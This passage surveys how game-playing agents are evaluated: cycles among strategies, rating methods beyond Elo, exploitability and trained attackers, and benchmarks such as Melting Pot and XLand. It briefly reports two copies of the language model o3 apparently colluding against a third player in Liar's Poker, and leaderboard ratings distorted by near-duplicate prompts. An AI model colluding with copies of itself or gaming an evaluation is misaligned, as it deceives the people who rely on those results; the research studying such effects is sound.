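Czarnecki and colleagues applied this to nine games: Hex, two sizes each of Go and Quoridor, tic-tac-toe, a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For each board game, they generated about 1,000 agents, some of which tried to lose, by running search programs with different depths and random seeds. For StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's training. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle.

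The evidence for Go comes only from 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow lower end in StarCraft II may come from the way AlphaStar trained. Later agents learned to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend themselves and so lost to nearly all the others.

Two games from game theory did not fit the pattern. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their forces among several fields, and the larger force wins each field. Blotto's clusters kept growing with skill because strong play means mixing unpredictably over many arrangements. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looked similar. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that theorists designed such games for study rather than enjoyment. This is less convincing for poker, since people play the full game for fun and good players also have to vary their bluffs. StarCraft II was the only one of the nine games with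 hidden information, so the hypothesis has little support for such games.

### How large a training population needs to be

If the hypothesis is right, a training population has to be large enough to cover the styles at its current level. As in rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only to beat its predecessor could go from C to B to A and back to C. None of the four agents in the table beats A, B and C, so an agent that has to beat all three must become better than those in the table.

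Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for any complete Nash cluster. A newcomer that beats every member of a cluster also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture. No agent in the same or a lower cluster can beat that mixture, because the mixture would then not be an equilibrium, so the newcomer must belong to a higher cluster.

In a simple simulation of the effect of population size, each population started with the weakest agents. At every step, the weakest available agent that beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations went round in cycles. Larger ones became stronger before they got stuck, and above a critical size, almost all reached the best strategies.

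Developers cannot calculate the critical size in advance, because they would have to search the whole game tree, which would already solve the game. They can reduce the size they need by starting from stronger play, for example by imitating humans, because the clusters should be smaller at that level. They can also add variety deliberately, as AlphaStar's developers did by training some agents to exploit the main ones.

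### Cycles in human chess and Xiangqi

Search programs may play quite differently from people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern in human games. They used data from two online chess sites with over a billion games, sampling 120,000 a month from the larger site, Lichess. They sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and calculated the average result for every pair of bands.

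They measured cycling by cluster size and by the number of three-way cycles that pass through each band. The four-agent example has one such cycle, which passes through A, B and C but not D. Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year studied. In a simulation like the one above, populations of 50 or more bands reached the best play.

Sanjaya and colleagues note that most players have ratings in this range, and suggest that players get stuck there because they face so many different counter-strategies. However, the method may explain part of the pattern. When no players from two bands had met, they used the result that Elo predicts, and Elo's predictions cannot contain cycles. Missing matchups are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players. Rating bands are also a crude substitute for strategies, because each band averages over many styles. A cycle between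 an attacking, a defensive and a positional player with equal ratings would not appear in the data.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used the same method on just over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Three-way cycles were most common among rating bands with average win rates between 40% and 60%. With so few games, chance results between closely matched bands could easily create cycles.

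Li and colleagues also give a rare example from self-play, in which three successive checkpoints of an AlphaZero program for Xiangqi appeared to form a cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. They played at least 100 games per pairing. With 100 games, the 95% interval for the 54% result runs from about 44% to 64%, so the cycle may not be real.

There is reasonable evidence that cycles are common at middling strength, at least among the agents that researchers have sampled. The evidence that cycles are rare among the best players is weaker, because there is little human data at that level and the board games with full results are tiny.

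### Alternatives to Elo

Several rating methods allow for cycles, and the four agents from the table show how they differ. If every pair plays equally often, A, B and C each average 1.7 wins over three games, one against each of the other agents. Elo therefore rates them equally and puts D 147 points lower. Copies shift Elo ratings here too. If a copy of A joins the pool, Elo rates C about 45 points above A.

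**Nash averaging**, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, rates each agent by its average margin against the equilibrium mixture. If there are several equilibria, it uses the most evenly spread one. A, B and C score 0 and D scores −0.4. Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings, because the copies only split the original's share of the mixture. In two-player zero-sum games, a computer can find the equilibrium efficiently.

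Nash averaging's main drawback is that it can discard most of the data. The method can also rate agents on tasks, by treating the choice of task as the opponent's move. Lanctot and colleagues compared eight agents on 54 Atari video games this way, and the equilibrium used only four of the games. When they added a random player and human scores, it again used four games, only one of which was in the first set. On a benchmark of eight tasks for language models, the method put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Nash averaging is therefore a cautious test of how agents do on the most difficult selection of tasks, but a poor summary of how they usually do.

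**Alpha-Rank**, which Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a model of evolution to rate strategies. Everyone in a population plays the same strategy until one member tries another at random. In the strictest version, the new strategy takes over if it beats the old one and disappears if it loses. A strategy's rating is the share of time that the population plays it in the long run. A, B and C each get a third, and D gets zero because it can never take over from another strategy.

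This version ignores how large the wins are, and adding copies of a strategy can change the shares. If a copy of A joins, two strategies can now replace B. B's share falls to a fifth, C's rises to two fifths, and the two copies of A share the other two fifths. Alpha-Rank's advantage is that it also works in games with many players or without strictly opposed interests, where a Nash equilibrium may be very hard to compute. But it still needs a result for every combination of players. Lanctot and colleagues considered a data set of 52,958 people who played the seven-player game Diplomacy, for which a table of these results would need more than $10^{32}$ entries.

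**Ordinal potential ratings** separate skill from cycles. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) train a neural network to give each player a skill score and several numbers that describe cycles. If one player beats another and no cycle connects them, the winner should have the higher score. Players in the same cycle should have the same score, so A, B and C share a score and D has a lower one. Adding a copy of a player should not change the order of the others, and the copy should get the same score as the original. In a sample of 20 AlphaStar agents, the method found nine levels: seven agents in strict order, then a cycle of 12, then one agent that lost to everyone.

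However, a single upset can merge levels. If D beat C 51% of the time, all four agents would be in one cycle and have the same score. Similarly, in the main tests, which used groups of 50 to 100 players, a single cycle ran through the whole group in most of the games, so Vadori and Savani turned off the skill score and used only the numbers that describe cycles. For AlphaStar, the method reproduced which player was stronger in 95% of pairings, compared with 86% for Elo. An extension of Elo that also describes cycles reached 92% and was faster to compute, which suggests that much of the improvement over Elo comes from using more numbers per player.

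**Social-choice methods** treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. Ranked pairs, for instance, accepts results in order from the largest margin to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. For the four agents, it accepts A over D, C over A and B over C, but skips A over B, the narrowest result in the cycle, so the final order is B, C, A, D. An agent that beats every other agent head-to-head always comes first, which Elo does not guarantee. Adding copies of an agent does not change the order of the other agents.

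Lanctot and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, a method that finds the equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins. In the example, with equally many games per pair, this gives the same mixture as Nash averaging: A a third, B half and C a sixth. To get a full ranking, they remove these winners and repeat the calculation, as in Nash clustering. This ranks B first, then A, C and D. B's share depends on the size of C's win over A, because the mixture needs B to counter C, so a large share does not mean that B is the strongest.

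Lanctot and colleagues used about 28,000 games from the Diplomacy data to rank the players, then predicted their order in 3,000 other games. Copeland's method, which compares agents by their head-to-head wins, made fewer errors than Elo and the other voting methods tested. But adding copies of an agent can distort Copeland's ranking. If the pool included a copy of A, C would have three wins and move ahead of B.

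| Method | Rating of the four agents | Effect of adding a copy of A | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | A, B and C equal, D 147 points lower | C takes the lead | very cheap |
| Nash averaging | A, B and C at 0, D at −0.4 | none | efficient for two players in a zero-sum game |
| Alpha-Rank (strictest version) | A, B and C a third each, D nothing | B's share falls, C's rises | grows steeply with the number of players per game |
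| Ordinal potential | A, B and C share a score, D lower | none on the order | requires training a neural network |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A, D | none on the order of the others | grows with the cube of the number of agents |
| Maximal lotteries (repeated) | B, A, C, D | the copies split A's share | efficient, needs only pairwise results |

### Redundant prompts on language-model leaderboards

Copies also cause problems on public leaderboards for language models, where users submit prompts and models receive Elo ratings based on which answers people prefer. The models do not learn from these contests, but their developers may select for a high rating. Suppose a model beats a rival on 300 of 500 prompts, and users then submit 250 near-copies of prompts on which it loses. Its win rate falls from 60% to 40%, although neither model has changed.

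*Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers repeatedly releasing models that maximise their Elo rating. The models increasingly specialised in whichever skill was most common in the initial prompts. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way of choosing test questions, made the specialisation worse.

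Their alternative turns evaluation into a three-player game. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, a third player chooses a prompt, and a judge compares the two models' answers. The king's payoff ranges from −1 to +1 depending on how strongly the judge prefers its model's answer, and the rebel receives the opposite. The prompt player's payoff is higher when the judge's preference is stronger, whichever answer wins. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, it receives −1, which discourages both from always choosing the same model. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other players keep to their equilibrium choices.

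A three-player game can have many equilibria, and the ratings depend on which one the method selects. The usual rule is to select the most evenly spread equilibrium, but this gives more weight to a prompt that appears ten times than to one that appears once. Liu and colleagues therefore devised a measure of spread that counts exact copies as one option.

They tested the method with 17 language models and 500 prompts. The equilibrium rankings were initially close to Elo's, with a few models moving by one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. Its Elo ranking had dropped considerably after 250 copies were added, but it was still first under the equilibrium ratings after 500. The equilibrium ratings were not robust to the added copies under the usual rule for selecting an equilibrium.

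These rankings are not good evidence about which model was best, because the judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which may have rated its own answers too highly. The result about copies is more reliable, since the judge's preferences stayed the same throughout. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the rankings changed gradually when the added prompts were similar but not identical.

Researchers also disagree about whether ratings should ignore repetition. If half of all users ask for help with programming, a developer may want programming to make up half the rating. Lanctot and colleagues oppose ignoring repeated tasks because evaluators would then have no way to give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues consider ignoring repeated prompts necessary on an open platform, where anyone can submit the same prompt many times. Whether repetition should count depends on whether it reflects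 real demand or results from accident or manipulation.

### Opponents outside the pool

Like Elo, all these methods only reweight results between agents or tasks already in the pool, and they cannot supply missing results.

In the four-agent example, every method ranks D last. Suppose someone then trains a fifth agent, E, that beats A, B and C 95% of the time but loses to D 80% of the time. The equilibrium now uses A 26% of the time, D 39% and E 35%. D, which was never chosen before, has the largest share, and B and C have dropped out. No one could have predicted this from the original table, and protection against copies would not have helped, because E is not a copy of any existing agent.

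## How is exploitability measured?

Exploitability measures how well an agent does against the best possible opponent instead of the opponents in a pool. A computer can find that opponent exactly in small games, but researchers have to approximate it in larger ones. They then measure how much the approximate opponent wins, which may be far less than the best opponent could win.

### The formula

In a two-player zero-sum game, player $i$'s game value $v_i^*$ is its average payoff when both sides play perfectly. It is zero in rock-paper-scissors, but in some games one side has an advantage. Let $\pi_i$ be player $i$'s policy and $b(\pi_i)$ the opponent's best response to it. The policy's shortfall is the difference between the game value and what the policy earns against that best response:

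$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)).$$

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define NashConv as the sum of the players' shortfalls and exploitability as the average:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi_i), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = \frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{\text{number of players}}.$$

Exploitability and NashConv are both zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's game value is minus the other's, so the two values cancel in the sum. NashConv is therefore the payoff from a best response in one seat plus the payoff from a best response in the other, and calculating it doesn't require solving the game first.

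For example, the earlier rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. It breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, so a match between them reveals no weakness. But it loses 0.25 per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper. If both players use this policy, each has a shortfall of 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25.

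Some papers report NashConv and others report exploitability, so the same result can look twice as large in one paper as in another. For random play in Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 4.74. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026) reports an exploitability of 2.37, which is half of 4.74 and therefore essentially the same result.

### Walking the game tree

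To find a best response exactly, a program works backwards from the possible endings of a game. At each decision, it picks the action with the highest average payoff against the fixed policy. If the game has hidden information, the program must pick a single action for each information state, which is a group of situations that the responding player cannot tell apart. It does this by weighting the payoffs in each situation by how likely that situation is.

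In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one of three cards: a jack, a queen or a king. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. Whoever faces a bet must call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose one player makes every choice at random, with equal probabilities, and the best responder acts second with the jack. If the random player bets, folding costs one chip and calling costs two, so the responder should fold. If the random player checks, checking loses one chip. Betting wins one chip if the random player folds and loses two if it calls, for an average loss of half a chip. The best response is therefore to bluff. Since the random player bets half the time, the jack loses 0.75 chips on average. The same reasoning gives the responder's average winnings for every card:

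| Responder's card | Acting first | Acting second |
|---|---|---|
| King | +1.50 | +1.75 |
| Queen | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Jack | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| Average | +0.50 | +0.42 |

The two averages add up to a NashConv of about 0.917. Half of that is 0.458, which matches the exploitability Reddi and colleagues report for random play.

This calculation becomes infeasible as games get larger. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size, has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues call the exact calculation barely feasible. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go has about $10^{170}$.

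Most research on learning algorithms has used much smaller games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists the games for which earlier papers reported exact exploitability. The most common was Leduc poker, with 936 information states, and the largest had 24,576.

Rudolph and colleagues extended the exact calculation of exploitability to five games with 6 million to 27 million information states. One is a version of liar's dice, in which players bid on the total number of dice showing a given face. The other four are two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

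The full trees of these games contain up to 29 billion states, so the program uses a more compact description. For each sequence of a player's own moves and observations, it stores the probability that the player's policy would choose those moves. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists of probabilities and the matrix $A$ contains the payoffs, the first player's average payoff is $x^\top A y$. To find the first player's best response to a fixed $y$, the program calculates $Ay$, which gives the value of each of the first player's sequences, and then makes one backward pass.

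This description is about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree, and the program generates the entries of $A$ as it needs them instead of storing them. Calculating exploitability takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. The best-response calculation in OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory for all five games on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

Exact calculations in 2026 still cover only games of about this size. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) used Rudolph and colleagues' program for one of the tic-tac-toe games, but could not calculate exploitability for Battleship on a 5×5 board or for 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. *BluffJAX* offers ten games but uses exploitability to score only Kuhn and Leduc poker.

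Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, tested game-playing programs on more than 400 games and calculated exploitability for three. The programs look ahead by guessing what their opponent is hiding. When a language model rewrote the guessing method to take account of the opponent's actions, exploitability rose from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in liar's dice, probably because a worst-case opponent can deceive a program that draws conclusions from the opponent's moves.

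### What a comparison of algorithms found

Many researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in games with hidden information, because self-play can cycle through best responses without converging. They instead adapted algorithms from game theory that provably approach an equilibrium in games small enough to store in a table. Rudolph and colleagues tested this belief by comparing four specialised algorithms with three generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make successful actions more likely.

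They tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each of the five games, with three random seeds per combination. They then trained the five best combinations again with ten new seeds. In total, they carried out 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the generic methods. One was uncompetitive in every game. Another, based on the policy-space response oracles described earlier, found an equilibrium in one Hex game on some seeds but did badly in most of the other games. The remaining two sometimes matched or came close to the generic methods.

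The settings may explain why earlier studies found the generic methods weak. These methods usually include a bonus for unpredictable play, and exploitability was lowest when the weight on this bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Such low values may be fine when there is no opponent, but an opponent can easily exploit predictable play.

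Rudolph and colleagues do not claim that their results are conclusive. Four of their five games are quite similar, they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and longer training might have changed the algorithms' ranking. They also tuned algorithms they expected to lose, although they published every run. For forecasters, the results suggest that an algorithm's theoretical guarantee does little to predict how exploitable a trained network will be, and that an ordinary training setting can matter more.

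### Local best response in poker

For no-limit poker, Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap approximation called local best response. The attacker cannot see the bot's cards, but it can look up how likely the bot is to take each action with any hand. It plays as follows:

1. At the start, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards that the bot could hold.
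2. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the bot would have acted that way with it. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. It estimates the average winnings from each of its own possible actions. To keep this simple, it assumes that the bot may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.
4. It chooses the action with the highest estimate, or folds if no estimate is above zero.

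For a bet of size $a$, the estimate in step 3 is

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\,[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\,],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ is what the attacker must pay to match the previous bet, $f$ is the chance that the bot folds, and $w$ is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. Suppose the pot is 100, there is no bet to match, and the attacker would win half the time by checking to the end, for an average of 50. If a bet of 100 makes the bot fold 40% of the time and the attacker beats the remaining hands 40% of the time, the bet is worth $40 + 0.6 \times (80 - 60) = 52$, slightly more than checking.

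Lisý and Bowling used local best response to test four bots that research teams and hobbyists had built for an annual computer poker competition. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in 2016. Losses are measured in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Fewer than 24 units per hand had separated the top three bots in their matches. Against local best response, every bot tested lost more than 3,180 units per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

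Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but the attacker won as much as 4,020 units per hand from Slumbot, compared with 3,302 from Act1. The bots' results against each other therefore did not show how exploitable they were or which was more exploitable.

The bots were weak because their designers had solved a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Most of the weakness came from merging hands. Against one bot, an attacker limited to the bet sizes in the simplified game won about as much as one that could choose from 56 actions.

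### Why a failed attack proves little

Local best response plays legal poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what the best possible opponent could win. High winnings prove that the bot has a serious weakness, but low winnings may only mean that local best response was a poor attacker.

In Lisý and Bowling's tests, an attacker won 619 units per hand against one bot when the attacker could bet from the first round, and 5,062 against the same bot when it had to check or call until the last two rounds. The attacker won less when it could bet early because it bet before it knew enough about the bot's hand.

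Another bot distinguished every possible hand but had planned for only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. An attacker limited to the same four actions lost 536 units per hand, although a full best response using those actions would have won 90. The attacker won 2,403 units per hand when it could use 56 actions, so the first test alone would have wrongly suggested that the bot was safe.

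### Training an attacker

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. Timbers and colleagues developed a more general method based on reinforcement learning. They freeze one player's policy, which makes it part of the environment, so learning to beat it becomes a single-agent task. Their attacker combines a neural network with a tree search like AlphaZero's.

They tested it on three very simple players in a version of no-limit poker with four actions, for which they could calculate the exact answer. The comparison gives NashConv in big blinds:

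| Policy under attack | Exact value | Local best response | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 |

Each method underestimated a different player's exploitability by about a third. Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it assumes that opponents always call. The trained attacker did better against random play, where planning several moves ahead helps. Using more than one kind of attacker and keeping the best result gives a tighter lower bound on exploitability.

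A trained attacker can also reveal more of an agent's weaknesses than a match against an excellent player. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent for 100,000 games. It lost 0.72 chips per game to a player very close to equilibrium, but a best response would have won about 2.39, which made the agent slightly more exploitable than random play. The near-equilibrium player won only 30% of that amount because it plays safely instead of adapting to its opponent's mistakes.

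In chess, the attacker beat a program that Timbers and colleagues had trained for 50,000 steps, but not the versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. These versions were far from perfect, since even the fully trained program could not beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, above difficulty level 5.

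In Go, the attacker learned to beat the program no matter how much search the program used, though it took longer to find the weakness when the program searched more. The program passed while stones that human players would have removed as dead were still on the board, so the attacker won under computer scoring. The program would have won under human scoring, so whether this counts as a weakness depends on the rules that apply where people use it.

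Training an attacker also takes a lot of computation. For large games, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day. In Leduc poker, an exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, while their method takes 150 seconds, so the method makes sense only when exact calculation is impossible.

### Comparing attackers' results

Since the result depends on the attacker, researchers can compare two agents fairly only if they give the attackers the same budget. Holeček and Lisý did this for 13-card Goofspiel. For each seat, they trained ten attackers against each frozen agent, tested every attacker over 100,000 games, and kept the best result. The estimated NashConv averaged 0.36 for agents trained with an existing algorithm and 0.17 for agents that also practised in a learned simulation of the game. The two kinds of agent showed no noticeable difference in direct matches.

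The same approach can show whether an agent becomes harder to exploit during training. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play in a small version of Liar's Poker. Three players each hold three hidden digits between 1 and 3. On each turn, a player either bids on how often a digit occurs across all the hands or challenges the previous bid. If the final bid is correct, the bidder receives one unit from each of the other players. Otherwise, the bidder pays each of them one unit.

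Dewey and colleagues froze Solly at various checkpoints and trained a separate attacker for each seat to play against two copies of each checkpoint. Each attacker had a small network and a million steps of training. The attackers earned an average of about 1.0 units per round, out of a possible 2, against a checkpoint from very early in Solly's training, and about 0.25 against later checkpoints. The attacker's seat made no material difference to these results.

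This is good evidence that Solly became harder for this kind of attacker to exploit. It does not show that three quarters of Solly's weaknesses had disappeared, because the remaining ones may have become harder for a small network to find. Dewey and colleagues partly addressed this by trying an attacker with layers four times as large, which did no better. But both attackers used the same learning method and could have missed the same weaknesses. With an average of 0.25, the attackers were also still making a steady profit.

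In a two-player version, Solly won about 19 units per 100 hands against GPT-4.1, a language model that had not trained for the game, and roughly broke even against expert human players. But it lost about 12 units per 100 hands against a trained attacker. Testing it only against people and language models would not have revealed this weakness.

### More than two players, and shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, a policy with an exploitability of zero cannot lose on average if it plays both seats equally often. This guarantee disappears with a third player. Li, Schultz and colleagues use a formula that covers any number of players, $n$:

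$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \left[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \right].$$

Exploitability averages what each player could gain by changing its policy alone, so it does not measure what two players could gain by changing together. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them one unit. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is zero. But if two players secretly agree to make the same random choice each round, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of one unit per round.

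Something similar can happen without an agreement. When Dewey and colleagues put Solly at a table with two copies of the language model o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while Solly lost 3 and the other copy lost 12. The copies rarely bluffed, so each could learn a lot about the other's hand from its bids. Dewey and colleagues say this is likely a "subtle form of collusion". Solly's loss is small and could be due to chance.

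In general-sum games, where the players' interests are partly shared, low exploitability may not be desirable. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5. Two cooperators have an exploitability of 2, because each could gain 2 by defecting. Two defectors have an exploitability of zero, although each earns only a third as much.

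### How likely a real opponent is to find the weakness

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position will lose every game to anyone who finds one winning line and repeats it. Timbers and colleagues point out that this makes it as exploitable as a program that always resigns, although it may be much stronger against real opponents. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to start winning.

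How hard an agent is to exploit depends on what the attacker can see and do. Lisý and Bowling's attacker could look up the bot's policy for every possible hand, whereas an opponent in a real match sees only the bot's actions and the cards it reveals. The bots' losses of more than three big blinds per hand are therefore not a forecast of their losses in competition. Those losses are more relevant if someone can copy the bot or practise against it without limit. Training an attacker usually takes many games against a frozen policy, which is easy to arrange if developers release the network, but harder if they limit access or update the agent regularly.

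## What do fixed benchmarks miss?

A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks that its authors choose in advance and give to every system in the same form. It works well if the authors know which skills they are looking for. But in competitive training, the skills worth learning depend on what opponents do, so agents can learn skills that nobody has written a test for. Someone writing a benchmark for hide-and-seek before the first run might have tested chasing, building and climbing ramps, but would have had no reason to test whether agents could ride on boxes.

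A fixed opponent is also a poor test, because an agent can learn a narrow trick that beats it. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in SPIRAL, which trained language models on simple games. One model trained only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% at training step 16 to 62.5% at step 384. Another model trained by self-play. Its win rate against its own copy from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%, but it improved more than the first model on reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model had learned to exploit fixed patterns in Gemini's play, although they infer this from the scores and do not identify the patterns.

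Some fixed opponents are so weak that good and bad players beat them about equally often. Liu and colleagues trained three specialist models on one game each and tested them on Pig Dice, which was new to all three. Each specialist won between 97% and 99% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when the specialists played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 56.7% and the negotiation specialist 1.1%.

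### Five tests for hide-and-seek agents

Baker and colleagues wrote five tests for their hide-and-seek agents, using the same kinds of objects and the same actions as the game. They trained the agents further on each test and compared them with two other groups, one that started from scratch and one that had first trained with intrinsic motivation (rewards for exploring).

| Test | Task | Result of the hide-and-seek agents |
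|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left and right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the intrinsically motivated agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then return to the starting point | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both groups |
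| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to reach it |

The hide-and-seek agents did better on three of the five tests, but Baker and colleagues describe the differences as "not drastic". They used only three random seeds for most tests and six for the blueprint test.

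They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek. Scores on lock and return rose with every stage, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. First-stage agents did much better on object counting than all later agents, which had lost this ability. Scores on the two construction tests depended little on the stage. First-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents that had spent most of their training building forts.

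The later agents built forts from the same kinds of boxes in the game itself, so the construction tests show only that this experience did not help much when the goal changed. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were "entangled" in the network and hard to adapt. They think the agents did better on three tests because they could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the arena, while the other two would have required reusing whole skills.

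The test procedure may have made this harder. Before the extra training, Baker and colleagues reset the last layer of the policy network, which turns the network's internal features into actions. An agent could have kept much of what it knew about building but had to relearn how to act on it. Or the hiders' skill may have been narrower than "building a shelter" suggests. They had learned to protect themselves from seekers, and sheltering a cylinder in an arena without seekers may have been too different a task. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

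The object-counting result is harder to attribute to the extra training. For that test, Baker and colleagues left the policy network unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the network's memory. The later agents had apparently stopped storing the information, or stored it in a form the classifier could not read.

None of the five scores shows whether an agent can surf on a box. Baker and colleagues chose abilities they believed their agents might eventually learn, such as remembering objects out of sight. They had already seen box surfing by watching the games, so the tests measured abilities they had in mind rather than revealing new ones.

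### Unfamiliar co-players: Melting Pot

Changing the other players can make a test less predictable. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) does this with a suite of 21 games for two to sixteen players. The games range from pure competition to pure cooperation, and many mix the two. Developers may train agents in these games for as long as they like. At test time, the agents play the same games with unfamiliar "background" agents and cannot learn any further. The suite has more than 80 combinations of games and background agents, called scenarios.

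In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority, and in others they are visitors who have to fit in with the habits of a group. A third type fills every position with copies of one agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves in the same way. Since rewards differ between scenarios, Leibo and colleagues rescaled them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}},$$

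where $R$ is the tested agents' average reward and $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest averages that any agent achieved in that scenario. As a rough guide to what was possible, they included agents that acted at random and "exploiters" that trained directly on the test scenario.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a normal version and a "prosocial" version whose players shared their rewards during training. In two coordination games, prosocial agents from two of the algorithms did about as well as normal agents during training, but their test scores were closer to those of random play. They had trained only with cooperative partners, so they had never learned to deal with players who exploited them. This weakness would not have been evident from training scores alone. However, in a game where players must stop harvesting to clean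 a river, only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

In a game about running chemical reactions, one algorithm did well in training and in the other scenarios, but badly when copies of a single agent filled every position. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

The exploiters did not always get the best scores, even though they had trained on the test. In two competitive games, the background agents were so strong that the exploiters could not learn to beat them. Agents trained by self-play did better because their opponents started weak and improved along with them. The best score achieved in a scenario may therefore be well below what is possible.

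Melting Pot tests more conditions than an ordinary benchmark, but its designers still chose them. They usually started with an idea of how a background agent should behave and then trained it with rewards for that behaviour. In the river game, for example, they made an agent that cleans only when others do. The background agents also do not adapt to the agent being tested, so a good score is weak evidence of how that agent would do against a best response.

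These results are now five years old, and researchers have since used the suite in different ways. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the rule that a test must always include unfamiliar situations. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of communication between agents, used four of the games but left out the test scenarios because it examined only cooperative performance. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) did reserve part of its Melting Pot material for testing. A result "on Melting Pot" may therefore not measure how agents perform with unfamiliar partners.

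### Unfamiliar games: XLand

DeepMind also varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the landscape and the rules. Each player's goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing the opponent. Hide-and-seek is one of the simplest games, with a single condition for each player. With about 200 conditions to combine, there are more than $10^{37}$ possible two-player games, some competitive and some cooperative. The researchers could therefore test agents on games, landscapes and co-players kept out of training.

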